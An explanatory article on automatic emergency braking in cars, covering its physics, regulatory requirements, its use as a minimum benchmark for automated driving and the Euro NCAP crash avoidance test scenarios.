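# Automatic emergency braking as a benchmark for automated driving

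## How automatic emergency braking works

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a safety system that applies a car's brakes without the driver when it predicts an imminent collision. UN vehicle rules call it an advanced emergency braking system (AEBS). Sensors at the front of the car measure the distance to the vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian ahead and how fast that distance is shrinking. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires AEB on new light vehicles from September 2029. Its rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), includes three functions in its definition of AEB: an alert to the driver, called forward collision warning; braking if the driver does not respond to the alert; and extra braking force if the driver brakes too weakly.

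Research on automatic emergency braking (AEB) began in the 1990s. In 2016, twenty carmakers that together held more than 99 percent of the American market promised to make a low-speed version standard, and according to NHTSA, about 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had AEB. Because the technology is now common, it is a natural benchmark for more ambitious systems. A car that steers and brakes for itself should at least avoid the crashes that a family car with AEB avoids, whether the vehicle ahead is a car or a motorcycle. How demanding that benchmark is depends on what AEB can do. At town speeds, it can often stop the car completely. Avoiding a crash is harder at motorway speeds, because AEB would have to brake while the driver might still be about to steer out of the way.

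### One emergency, step by step

A driver might be looking at a phone while travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 metres a second) towards a stationary car at the end of a queue. To detect the stationary car, most cars use a forward radar and a camera, though some use only a camera. The radar measures distance and closing speed from the echoes of its radio waves. The camera identifies the type of object and its exact position across the lane, which radar does poorly.

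A single detection is a weak reason to brake, so the software has to match echoes and images from successive moments to the same object, estimate how the object moves and check whether its path meets the car's. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage for an experimental car in Munich with a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The car's software discards every laser return outside the strip of road the car is about to cover, groups the remaining points into objects and follows them from scan to scan. It normally brakes only if the danger persists over several scans, so that one noisy measurement does not stop the car. It can brake sooner for an object that is already very close and blocks enough of the path, because the lidar gives the object's position before the software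 has a reliable estimate of its speed. At 60 km/h, the car travels 1.7 metres during every tenth of a second spent confirming the danger.

With a distance and a speed in hand, the system computes time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed:

time to collision = distance ÷ (speed of the car − speed of the object)

In the example, the time to collision is 4.8 seconds at 80 metres from the queue and 2 seconds at 33 metres. The formula assumes neither vehicle changes speed. Two cars driving a metre apart at the same speed therefore have an infinite time to collision. If the front car brakes, the real time left is shorter than the computed time. Designers therefore also use other measures, such as the deceleration the car would need to stop short of the object.

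The system then warns the driver, usually with a sound and a light. UN Regulation 152, the international AEB rule for passenger cars and vans, sets the latest point at which the warning must come. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft, reproduces the text. If the car is closing on another car too fast for the system to avoid a crash, the warning must come at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking. That gives a driver with a phone in hand very little time to look up, understand and brake. If the crash can't be foreseen that early, the warning may come together with the braking. Australia proposed dropping the 0.8-second requirement in 2026, and the industry agreed. Australia withdrew the proposal after others raised safety concerns, according to the June minutes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

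Many systems pre-charge the brakes around the time of the warning. A pump raises the brake fluid pressure just enough to bring the pads up to the discs, so the brakes act sooner if emergency braking follows. If the driver still does nothing, the system commands emergency braking. Regulation 152 requires it to demand a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² at this stage, which means the car loses 5 metres per second of speed every second. Good brakes on a dry road can deliver nearly twice that.

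### The last moment to brake

How late can the full command come? A car that brakes from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* needs *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed on the way down is *v*/2, so it covers

distance = *v*² ÷ 2*a*

Dividing that distance by the speed at which the car arrives gives the time to collision at the last useful moment:

time to collision = *v* ÷ 2*a*

To avoid hitting a stationary object, a car must start braking before the time to collision falls below half the time it needs to stop. The factor is one half because time to collision assumes that the car keeps its current speed. Regulation 152 describes a good dry road as one on which a car can decelerate at 9 m/s² or more. At 9 m/s², a car travelling at 60 km/h must start braking at least 15.4 metres from the object, 0.93 seconds before it would hit it. At 100 km/h, it must start at least 42.9 metres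 away, 1.54 seconds before impact. The distance is proportional to the square of the speed, and the time is proportional to the speed.

Real brakes do not reach full force at once. In *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues use a delay of 0.065 seconds before a compact car begins to slow. Its deceleration then rises by 25 m/s² each second, reaching 9 m/s² after another 0.36 seconds. Together, the delay and the gradual rise make the last moment to brake about a quarter of a second earlier at any of the speeds below.

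| Speed | Distance, full force at once | Time to collision, full force at once | Distance, with build-up | Time to collision, with build-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 6.9 m | 0.62 s | 9.5 m | 0.86 s |
| 60 km/h | 15.4 m | 0.93 s | 19.5 m | 1.17 s |
| 80 km/h | 27.4 m | 1.23 s | 32.8 m | 1.48 s |
| 100 km/h | 42.9 m | 1.54 s | 49.6 m | 1.79 s |
| 120 km/h | 61.7 m | 1.85 s | 69.8 m | 2.10 s |

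These figures assume a known road and a known car, but an AEB computer has to estimate the grip of the tyres, the load and the slope. Karjol and Alawneh (2026), in *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty*, simulated thousands of stops from around 108 km/h with a gentler braking command of 6 m/s², randomly varying these factors and the initial speed. The average stop took 79.2 metres. A system that triggered at exactly that distance would still hit the object in about 47 percent of cases, and cutting the risk to 1 percent took 111.1 metres, 40 percent more. That margin is probably too large for a real car, because much of the spread comes from the initial speed. The simulation varied it by 2 metres a second, enough to shift the stopping distance by 10 metres, and a real car measures its speed much more accurately. Still, the simulation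 also left out every error in detecting the object, and it correctly shows that a designer who wants to be nearly sure of stopping has to make the car brake appreciably earlier than the average stop requires.

### The last moment to steer

A driver can also go round. For a given speed there is a last point beyond which no steering will clear the obstacle, a notion that *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) traces to work by Shiller and Sundar in 1998. A simple estimate of it needs only the sideways distance *y* that the car has to move and the sideways acceleration *a* that its tyres can give. Since *y* = ½*at*², the time needed is

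*t* = √(2*y* ÷ *a*)

The time a car needs to steer around a target does not depend on its forward speed. Esquer and colleagues assume a car 1.8 metres wide, a target 1.6 metres wide and a safety margin of 0.2 metres, so a car heading for the centre of the target must move 1.9 metres to the side. At a lateral acceleration of 9 m/s², that takes 0.65 seconds. The distance the car travels forward in that time is *v* × *t*, which grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. The two distances are equal when *v*/2*a* = 0.65 seconds, where the braking deceleration *a* is also 9 m/s², which happens at 42 km/h. Above that speed, the car can avoid the target by steering even when it is too close to stop in time.

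The estimate makes steering look more effective than it is, because no car reaches full sideways acceleration the instant the wheel turns, and a driver who swerves also has to straighten up in the next lane. Esquer and colleagues simulated a complete lane change of 3.5 metres, using steering movements a skilled driver could make, and compared it with a full stop at 10 m/s², including the time the brakes take to build up. For a stationary car directly ahead, the speed above which a driver could steer later than brake was between 50 and 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, the last point for steering was 16.8 metres, or 1.01 seconds, from the target, and the last point for braking was 18.2 metres, or 1.09 seconds. When the target was offset so that only half of it was in the way, steering was already possible later than braking at 50 km/h, at 0.86 seconds from the target compared with 0.95. Above medium speeds,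 the steering time stayed roughly constant, while the braking time kept increasing, reaching nearly 2 seconds at 120 km/h.

### Why the brakes come on late

At 100 km/h, the car must begin braking 1.79 seconds before impact to stop in time, but the driver can still steer clear until about 1 second before impact. The car travels 22 metres between these two limits. Over that distance, the system must already be braking to prevent the crash, while a driver who is about to pull out and overtake has done nothing wrong. From the outside, that driver is hard to tell apart from one who is looking at a phone.

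Seiniger (2021), in *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles*, a presentation from Germany's federal road research institute, argues that an intervention is safe once the driver can no longer avoid the crash by steering, because the system cannot reliably detect what the driver intends and usually does not detect the whole scene. Seiniger puts that moment at about 1 second before impact for cars and about 2 for trucks, largely independent of speed, and concludes that regulators can only require braking from then on. At 40 km/h, a car can still stop in time, because the last moment to brake (0.86 seconds before impact) comes after the driver can no longer steer clear. At 100 km/h, a car that waits until then has already used up most of the distance it needs to stop.

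*A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites an older survey of driving experiments and accident data by Adams and Place, which found that people in an emergency are more likely to brake than to steer, even where steering would serve them better. On that evidence, AEB waits for a manoeuvre that many drivers will never make. But the same survey found that drivers are more inclined to steer at higher speeds and shorter distances, which is where steering conflicts with AEB, so designers still have to account for drivers who steer.

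Some designs build the steering limit into the trigger. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) compares four algorithms for protecting cyclists and pedestrians. The first uses time to collision alone to trigger full braking. The second also requires that the car can no longer swerve clear, and the third, which is stricter, that neither the car nor the cyclist can. The fourth steers automatically when braking can no longer prevent the crash, and brakes to reduce the severity of the impact when neither braking nor steering can prevent it. All four start with lighter braking, at 4 m/s², between 1.5 and 0.5 seconds before impact, and increase to 9 m/s² only later. Starting lightly is sensible because half a second of light braking takes 7 km/h off the speed, and if the alarm was false, the car behind has more time to react than it would have to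 a full stop.

Pedestrians are even less predictable, since they can stop or turn almost instantly. Esquer and colleagues assume that a pedestrian can stop within about a metre, so their system acts only once the pedestrian is within a metre of the car's path. If someone runs across at 8 km/h and would be hit by the middle of the bonnet, the system has roughly 0.86 seconds before impact. Full braking then prevents the collision only if the car is travelling at up to 40 km/h.

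The opposite error is a false activation, in which AEB brakes when there is no real danger of a crash. This can injure people who were otherwise safe, because the driver behind does not expect a car to brake hard on an open road. It also has far more opportunities to happen, since a driver may go for years without needing AEB but passes parked cars on bends every day. The standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards from driver assistance and automation that works as designed, uses unintended AEB braking as an example. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the limit that the standard proposes: AEB must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Dividing the distance that all vehicles in a country travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions there gives the average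 distance between such collisions. The comparison is strict in that most needless braking ends without a crash, but lenient in that AEB does not prevent every rear-end collision included in the count.

Carmakers and the American regulator have argued over this trade-off. NHTSA's 2024 rule requires cars to avoid any contact in its track tests, at speeds up to 100 km/h. The industry's trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, objected that higher speeds force the system to predict and intervene earlier, when its predictions are more often wrong. Toyota added that software can be made to allow for curves and parked cars but cannot determine what the driver in front intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians who change course after the car has begun to brake. The Alliance also simulated a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction. The car had to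 respond within 0.35 seconds, faster than a human driver following behind could.

In a reply published in November 2024 under the same title as the rule, NHTSA called these objections largely speculative, because the companies had brought no data on how often false braking would occur and the agency knew of none. Its own analysis assumed that the rate would stay as it is in current cars. The agency relied on the rule's two false-activation tests, on well-designed systems that keep updating their estimate as the object comes nearer, and on recalls for any remaining cases. There have already been several such recalls. The assumption of an unchanged rate is the weak point, since the arithmetic above gives a reason to expect some increase. A car that must stop from a higher speed has to brake further ahead of the moment at which the driver runs out of room to steer. The agency's better argument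 is that it puts the benefits of the rule at 17 to 21 times the costs, so false braking would have to become much more common to cancel out the net benefit.

Better sensors and software can reduce both missed emergencies and false activations, but in any given car, a trigger set to detect more real emergencies will also brake for more false ones. A UN working group that began meeting in April 2026 is due to revise Regulation 152 by September 2028. Its brief covers both higher speeds at which cars must avoid a crash and ways to avoid false activation (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA*, 2026).

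### The driver can overrule it

The driver can override the braking because the system may be wrong. Under Regulation 152, a conscious action, such as turning the wheel or pressing the accelerator to the floor (a "kick-down"), must be enough to do this at any time. A 2012 EU rule, *Requirements and tests for the type-approval of motor vehicles*, went further and accepted any positive action that showed the driver was aware of the emergency, including using the indicator.

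Letting drivers override AEB carries a risk, because the car has to infer their awareness from how they steer and use the pedals. In *Will it stop?*, Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026) tested two production cars on a Dutch track for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They told their drivers to steer as little as possible on the way to the target, because the system may take steering as a sign that the driver is engaged and hold back the brakes. A distracted driver who corrects the car's line at the wrong moment could in principle lose AEB in the same way.

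### Stationary objects, and crashes that AEB only softens

In all the formulas above, *v* is the closing speed. A car doing 100 km/h behind a lorry doing 80 km/h closes at only 20 km/h, and full braking from about 3 metres away is enough to match the lorry's speed. If the lorry is standing still, the same car needs almost 50 metres. This longer braking distance is the first reason why stationary objects are hard to handle at high speed.

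The second difficulty is detection. To give 0.8 seconds of warning and still stop from 100 km/h, the system must decide to act when the obstacle is 72 metres away. At that distance, a car 1.8 metres wide fills less than 1.5 degrees of the view, and a motorcycle much less. Radar works best on objects that move relative to the road. The echoes from a stopped car, a sign gantry and a bridge all close at exactly the car's own speed, and a radar that measures height poorly can confuse an object in the lane with one above it. Software that braked for every such echo would brake under bridges, so designers tend to want the camera to confirm a stationary object before they let the car react to it at speed. The performance limits in the Australian Government's text of Regulation 152 reflect the same difficulties. They apply only if there are no overhead obstructions close to the car, the surroundings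 do not reflect radar strongly, and the vehicle ahead has no extreme shape or radar signature.

When AEB acts too late to stop the car, it still has some effect, and engineers speak of mitigating a crash as opposed to avoiding it. If braking at deceleration *a* begins at distance *d*, the speed at impact is

√(*v*² − 2*ad*)

Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, and a small delay in braking can greatly increase the impact speed. Suppose the system waits until 1 second before impact and then brakes at 9 m/s² with the build-up described above. The car stops in time from any speed up to just under 50 km/h. From 60 km/h it hits the object at 26 km/h, although it began braking only a sixth of a second too late. From 80 km/h it hits at 50 km/h, and from 100 km/h at 71 km/h. Regulation 152 follows the same pattern,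 requiring cars to avoid the collision fully at low speeds and permitting a limited impact speed at higher ones.

Even slow impacts can injure people. NHTSA estimates that a pedestrian hit at no more than 5 mph (8 km/h) has a 75 percent chance of a minor injury and a 1 percent chance of a serious or worse one. For people in cars, a collision at a speed difference of 10 mph carries a 21.9 percent chance of a minor injury and a 0.7 percent chance of a serious one. When Toyota and Volkswagen asked the agency to allow contact at up to 10 km/h in its tests, it calculated that the change would cause an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death a year among pedestrians alone. Braking that only reduces the impact speed still helps, particularly from high speeds, where each km/h removed makes more difference. But a test that records only whether the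 car braked leaves out most of what matters to the person in front of it, such as whether the car hit them and at what speed.

### Who watches the road

A modern car may run several systems on the same radar and camera, and people easily confuse them. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels in its standard J3016. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 lists emergency intervention systems such as AEB separately from Levels 1 to 5. This is reasonable because AEB intervenes only briefly and leaves the driving to the driver. The most useful way to tell the systems apart is by who has to watch the road.

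| System | What it does | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| AEB | Brakes in an emergency | The driver |
| Adaptive cruise control (Level 1) | Holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead | The driver |
| Supervised driving automation (Level 2), such as Ford BlueCruise or Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Steers, brakes and accelerates | The driver |
| Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) | Does the whole driving task while it is on | Nobody, though at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request |

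Adaptive cruise control is the system drivers most often confuse with AEB, since both brake for the car in front. In track tests, Cellina and colleagues found that cruise control began slowing the cars gently and over a wide range of distances, while AEB went from first applying the brakes to braking hard almost at once. They brake differently because drivers use cruise control to manage the gap to the car ahead, which calls for early, mild braking, but need AEB only when a crash is about to happen.

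Supervised driving automation also steers, which removes most of the driver's work, but the driver must still watch the road. If the software misses a stationary car, the driver is supposed to notice, and AEB may be the last defence if the driver doesn't. An automated driving system has no supervising driver as a backup. AEB delays braking because the driver might be about to swerve, but an automated driving system doesn't need to wait, since the same software plans both the steering and the braking.

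## Why emergency braking is used as a minimum for driving automation

People who want driving automation to be at least as good as AEB may be asking for different things. The equipment floor requires AEB, or something at least as good, to remain active while the automation drives. The test floor requires the automation to avoid every collision that AEB avoids in standard track tests. The crash-rate floor requires the automation to crash no more often on the road than people driving cars that have AEB.

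A car can meet the equipment floor and the test floor and still fail the crash-rate floor. Suppose a car steers itself on the motorway with AEB on. On the test track, it avoids everything AEB avoids, because AEB brakes whenever the driving software misses a target. On the road, its owners get used to the car driving and start reading messages. Occasionally, when the car is travelling at 110 km/h, the software misses a stationary car, and at that speed AEB may only soften the impact. A driver steering by hand would be more likely to be watching the road. If this happens often enough, the car crashes more often than the same model without the automation.

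### The argument

The case for AEB as a minimum has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nearly all new cars already have AEB.
2. Handing the driving to software should not remove protection that people inside and outside the car already had.
3. The automation perceives at least as much as AEB does, and it need not wait for a driver to act.
4. So if the automation hits something that AEB would have avoided, it has a defect.

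The conclusion works in one direction only. A system that matches AEB in every test may still run red lights.

NHTSA's figure for the prevalence of AEB counts cars with "some form of AEB", as Chase (2026) puts it in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, and that covers a wide range of performance. NHTSA's 2024 rule would have held every new car to the same tests from September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 the agency extended the deadline to 2031. Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers, finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the deployment of automated vehicles, which also use automatic braking.

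Until the rule applies, there is no single level of AEB performance in America to compare automation with. The simplest solution is to compare each car with the automation on to the same car with it off. Buyers already get the car's AEB, so a fair minimum is that turning the automation on must not take away the car's ability to avoid the crashes it avoids with the automation off.

### Protection that people already had

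The premise about existing protection rules out some trade-offs that might be worth making. For example, an automated car could cause far fewer crashes at junctions but slightly more with stationary vehicles, and fewer people would be hurt overall. The premise therefore needs a justification, even though it sounds obvious.

One reason is that the added risk can fall on people who did not choose the automation, such as a motorcyclist stopped at the end of a queue in front of the car. The riders' federation FEMA wants more than AEB can offer. In its *Tesla's self-driving technology has serious issues with detecting motorcycles* (2025), the conditions for calling such a system safe include a "perfectly working fallback system" that can always brake or avoid a crash if the human does not react.

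The other reason is that carmakers rarely have to give up AEB to keep a car's advantage at junctions. Pan and colleagues describe designs in which emergency braking runs as an independent safety channel beside the main driving software, so a car can have both. However, AEB can also brake needlessly and interrupt a correctly planned manoeuvre.

### Seeing more does not guarantee braking

AEB works with limited information. Pan and colleagues note that production AEB systems start from a list of tracked objects, deal mainly with motion along the road and do not use the path an automated driving system has planned. The driving system has access to that path and usually has more sensors.

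A driving system can still do worse than AEB. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) reports on a simulation of a driving model, a neural network that turns camera images into driving decisions, with and without a simple AEB that ran ten times a second. In 11 scenes, the model caused a collision on its own but earned a full score with AEB on. The obstacle was evidently visible in the camera images, since AEB detected it there. It seems fair to call a driving system defective if it has this information and still hits the obstacle.

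AEB did not prevent every collision. Some obstacles stayed outside the strip of road it monitored until shortly before impact. When the researchers replayed the runs with a wider strip, AEB detected most of these obstacles earlier but also braked needlessly. In one scene, a sudden jump in the estimated distance made the software restart its tracking of the obstacle, and the brakes came on about half a second before impact. In another, AEB slowed the car from 33 km/h to less than 3 km/h, but the car still touched the obstacle.

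So the premise about perception holds for the information available to the automation. It doesn't cover how well the software uses that information, which is a good reason to test the software.

### A low bar at speed

The Dutch track tests by Cellina and colleagues show how much braking earlier helps. Cruise control, which in a few runs began braking more than 3.6 seconds before the projected impact, stopped the cars short of a stationary dummy car in nearly all the standard runs, at speeds of up to 120 km/h, though it succeeded somewhat less often from 80 km/h. AEB succeeded every time below 40 km/h but was less reliable above that speed. In 20 runs at up to 70 km/h, the safety driver had to step in four times.

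These results support the complaint that AEB is a low standard. If ordinary cruise control already does better in the same cars, a far more ambitious system that only matched AEB at high speed would achieve very little.

However, the test probably makes AEB look somewhat worse than it is. A cone beside the track marked the last point at which the safety driver could safely swerve, and Cellina and colleagues counted a run as a failure if AEB had not intervened by then. Many AEB systems are designed to wait until roughly that moment. If the driver had stayed on course, AEB could still have stopped the car or made the crash less severe in some of the four failed runs. Twenty runs are also too few to establish how performance changes with speed. The estimated odds of failure rose by 3.9 percent for each extra km/h, but the uncertainty range included no effect.

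A low minimum is still useful because falling below it is stronger evidence of a fault than missing a demanding target. An automated car that falls below it has failed at something that family cars that cannot drive themselves can do. But meeting the minimum at 110 km/h is weak evidence of safety, so regulators need a higher standard for approval, such as the performance of a careful driver.

### Avoiding the emergency altogether

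Good drivers leave enough room that they seldom have to brake hard, and automated systems can do the same. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) illustrates this with a "safety shield", software that checks a driving system's commands and corrects the dangerous ones. In the case shown, the shield acted earlier than the standard emergency brake and avoided a collision while braking less and decelerating more gently. A test of last-second braking alone would not measure this benefit. In principle, a system could prevent more crashes than AEB overall and still perform worse than AEB once an emergency has begun.

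A late reaction also cannot prevent some collisions. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts an object into the path of a driving model to test whether the model reacts. With a look-ahead time of half a second, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not have prevented the collision in 22 percent of the samples in one data set and 28 percent in another. This is consistent with the formula for the last moment to brake. With half a second left and 8 m/s² available at once, a car can stop for a stationary object only from 29 km/h or less.

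These are good reasons not to score a car on how hard it brakes at the end, but weaker reasons to reject the test as a minimum. The test requires only that the car avoid the collision, so a car that slows down four seconds early passes. Foresight also can't prevent every emergency, because other people create some of them. If the car in front pulls out at the last moment and reveals a stopped one, late braking may be the only option. Late braking often works. At the longer look-ahead times in *ReactBench-AD*, braking could have prevented every collision.

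A cautious system that brakes badly in an emergency would meet the crash-rate floor but not the test floor. Its developer should improve the braking and keep the caution, since a system can have both. *Towards Responsible AI* includes a set-up that ran the shield and the emergency brake together and gave the brake priority whenever both produced an action.

### Crashes that AEB was not built for

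AEB deals with a few kinds of crash, and engineers tune it to standard tests in which a car approaches its target at a steady speed. Cellina and colleagues found a hint that it works less well when the speed varies. In the seven successful runs they analysed for this, the car's speed varied by about 3 percent on the way to the target, compared with about 16 percent in five unsuccessful runs. The unsteady approach may have made AEB less effective, but 16 percent is a lot for someone trying to hold a constant speed, and some of the variation might come from the drivers' own evasive action.

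Matching a system this narrow leaves most of driving untested. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020), an older study of what causes crashes, shows more clearly how much is left out. The three worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that also rates cars. They asked how many crashes would remain if automated cars perceived the road better than people but otherwise made the same choices.

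Their data came from a federal survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007. Mueller (2022), in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, gives the details: 5,471 crashes reported to the police between 6 a.m. and midnight, each with an ambulance call and at least one towed vehicle, weighted to represent about 2.19 million crashes nationally. The team sorted the drivers' contributions into five groups:

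- sensing and perceiving, such as distraction or failing to recognise a hazard in time
- predicting, such as misjudging a gap or another driver's speed
- planning and deciding, such as driving too fast for the conditions or following too closely
- execution and performance, such as a wrong or inadequate evasive manoeuvre
- incapacitation, through alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep

They assumed that automated cars would prevent every crash that involved an incapacitated driver (10 percent) and every crash in which perception was the only driver-related problem (23 percent). That left 67 percent of crashes. Planning errors contributed to 41 percent of all crashes, execution errors to 23 percent and prediction errors to 17 percent. Some crashes involved more than one type of error. Speeding alone played a part in 23 percent.

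Even the 33 percent was optimistic, because IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) assumed that every vehicle on the road would be self-driving, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions. The 67 percent assumed that developers would copy human choices, so it was not a prediction of how automated cars would perform. A car that keeps to the speed limit and leaves a proper gap already departs from those choices. IIHS argued that developers would have to deliberately put safety ahead of speed and convenience. It gave the 2018 Uber crash as an example of a car that eventually recognised a pedestrian but failed to predict that she would cross.

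The crashes in the survey happened long before AEB became common. AEB now prevents some perception crashes, such as when a driver looks away and runs into a queue. It also brakes for drivers who have fallen asleep. So compared with people driving today's cars, an automated car whose only advantage was better perception would probably prevent less than a third of crashes. To do much better than AEB, automation has to make better decisions, which AEB tests barely measure.

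### Training for the test

Test organisations publish their scenarios, speeds and dummy targets, so a developer can train for them. A pass may therefore show only that the car handles the published cases. A car can also pass while driving poorly. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the driving software Autoware.Universe completed 150 runs of one test without a collision. The assessors certified it but added that "avoiding collision does not imply adequate behavior". The software braked harder than necessary in nine low-risk runs, and in the most demanding runs it braked too gently to stop 0.75 metres short.

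The problem casts doubt on passes much more than on failures, since failing a test is worse when the car's maker knew its contents in advance. Testers can also change the details, as Cellina and colleagues did by adding runs at night and with the dummy shifted to one side. Crash rates are the best check, because nobody can train for the particular crashes that a fleet will encounter over several years.

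The tests change too. The UN group revising Regulation 152 also plans to add requirements for pedestrians at night, so an automated car that meets today's minimum could fall short of the next one without having got worse. This makes results harder to compare across years, but if the purpose is to preserve the protection that an ordinary new car offers, the minimum has to rise as those cars improve. A fair comparison uses AEB from cars of the same age as the automated car.

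### Who states the minimum outright

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rule for supervised driving automation, requires the car to have AEB and forbids the automation from deactivating or suppressing AEB's braking. The automation itself only has to "aim to" avoid a collision or make it less severe. The regulation uses that phrase for things a system should generally do but may not always manage.

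The UN clause protects AEB that is switched on. IIHS's *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024) goes further by saying that drivers should not be able to use the automation at all with AEB off. Of the 14 systems rated in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, three scored "good" for safety features and eight scored "poor", including Ford BlueCruise and both Tesla systems. The safety features category also covers lane-departure protection, so a poor score does not prove that a driver could use the automation with AEB off.

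The UN's proposed global rule for automated driving systems would require manufacturers to document a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task safely, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The summary mentions no comparison with AEB. A separate proposal would add special provisions to Regulation 152 for vehicles with such systems.

Other sources only imply a minimum. IIHS (2024) compared crash rates and reported that partial automation in BMW and Nissan cars brought no safety benefit beyond features such as AEB, but it did not make that comparison a requirement. A system that neither increased nor reduced the safety benefit of AEB would still meet the crash-rate minimum. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the US National Transportation Safety Board, made a similar judgement in March 2026 when she described partial automation systems as "convenience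 features rather than safety enhancements" (quoted in ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*).

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, comes closest to setting a minimum through testing. Under its *Assisted Driving* (2026), a car earns a full point in a collision test if cruise control, AEB or the two together avoid the target, which may be a car, motorcyclist, cyclist or pedestrian. Slowing by more than 30 km/h before hitting a car or motorcyclist earns half a point. In one of the harder tests, the vehicle in front moves aside to reveal the target at a time to collision of 2 seconds, instead of the 3 seconds in the cruise control tests, which leaves less time to brake early.

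But the protocol adds the points into a total and does not require the automation to match AEB in every test. The motorcyclist tests are worth 27.5 of the 200 points for assisted driving, and the top grade, "very good", requires 160. On points alone, a car could fail every motorcyclist test and still receive the top grade.

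## The Euro NCAP crash avoidance tests

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) tests new cars and gives each a rating of up to five stars. The rating is voluntary, so a carmaker can legally sell a car that does badly, but carmakers advertise good results and design their cars to get them. In January 2026 a new rating scheme took effect, which Euro NCAP (2025) described as the largest revision since the overall rating began in 2009. Each car now receives a score out of 100 in each of four stages:

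- safe driving, which includes driver monitoring, speed assistance and adaptive cruise control
- crash avoidance, which includes AEB and lane keeping
- crash protection, which covers the body structure, seatbelts and airbags
- post-crash safety, which covers emergency calls and getting people out of the car

Under Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), five stars normally require at least 80 points in every stage, so good airbags cannot make up for poor AEB. In 2026 a car needs only 70 points in crash avoidance, but the threshold rises to 80 in 2027. A car that falls just short in one stage can also use up to five surplus points from a neighbouring stage.

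Cars earn most of their points for AEB in the frontal collision tests, which are worth 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance. Of those 60 points, 24 are for tests with car targets, 16 for motorcyclists, and 10 each for pedestrians and cyclists. The other 40 points are for tests of lane departures and low-speed collisions, such as opening a door into a cyclist.

### The scenarios

The table lists the scenarios in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), with speeds in km/h.

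| Target | Scenario | Speed of test car | Speed of target | Overlap | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Stationary ahead | 10–80 | 0 | −25 to 125% | Day |
| Car | Slower ahead | 30–130 | 20–70 | −25 to 125% | Day |
| Car | Braking ahead | 30–130 | Same as test car | −25 to 125% | Day |
| Car | Head-on: drifting across, or overtaking (two tests) | 30–100 | 50–100 | 25–100% | Day |
| Car | Oncoming while the test car turns | 10–25 | 30–80 | 50% | Day |
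| Car | Crossing at a junction | 20–80 | 20–80 | 50% | Day |
| Motorcyclist | Stationary ahead | 10–80 | 0 | 10–90% | Day |
| Motorcyclist | Braking ahead | 30–130 | Same as test car | 10–90% | Day |
| Motorcyclist | Oncoming while the test car turns | 10–25 | 30–80 | 50% | Day |
| Motorcyclist | Crossing at a junction | 20–80 | 20–80 | Side of car, near the front | Day |
| Pedestrian | Adult walking ahead | 10–80 | 5 | 10–75% | Day and night |
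| Pedestrian | Adult walking across from the near side | 10–60 | 5 | 10–90% | Day and night |
| Pedestrian | Adult running across from the far side | 10–60 | 8 | 10–90% | Day and night |
| Pedestrian | Child emerging from behind parked cars | 10–60 | 5 | 25–75% | Day and night |
| Pedestrian | Adult crossing the road the car turns into | 10–25 | 5 | 10–90% | Day |
| Cyclist | Riding ahead | 20–80 | 15–20 | 10–75% | Day |
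| Cyclist | Crossing from the near side | 10–60 | 15 | 10–90% | Day |
| Cyclist | The same, from behind parked cars | 10–60 | 10 | 10–90% | Day |
| Cyclist | Crossing from the far side | 10–60 | 20 | 10–90% | Day |
| Cyclist | Crossing the road the car turns into | 10–25 | 15 | Front or side of car | Day |

Overlap is the point on the front of the car where the target would hit without braking. 0% is the kerb-side edge, 50% the middle and 100% the far edge. Below 0% or above 100%, the centre of the car ahead lies outside the test car's path and only one corner is in the way. The split between day and night follows *Euro NCAP Test Scenarios for Protocol Specification Years 2026–2028*, a guide from MathWorks, which sells software for simulating the tests. Only pedestrians have standard tests at night. When the pedestrian is walking ahead of the car, these tests use no street lighting.

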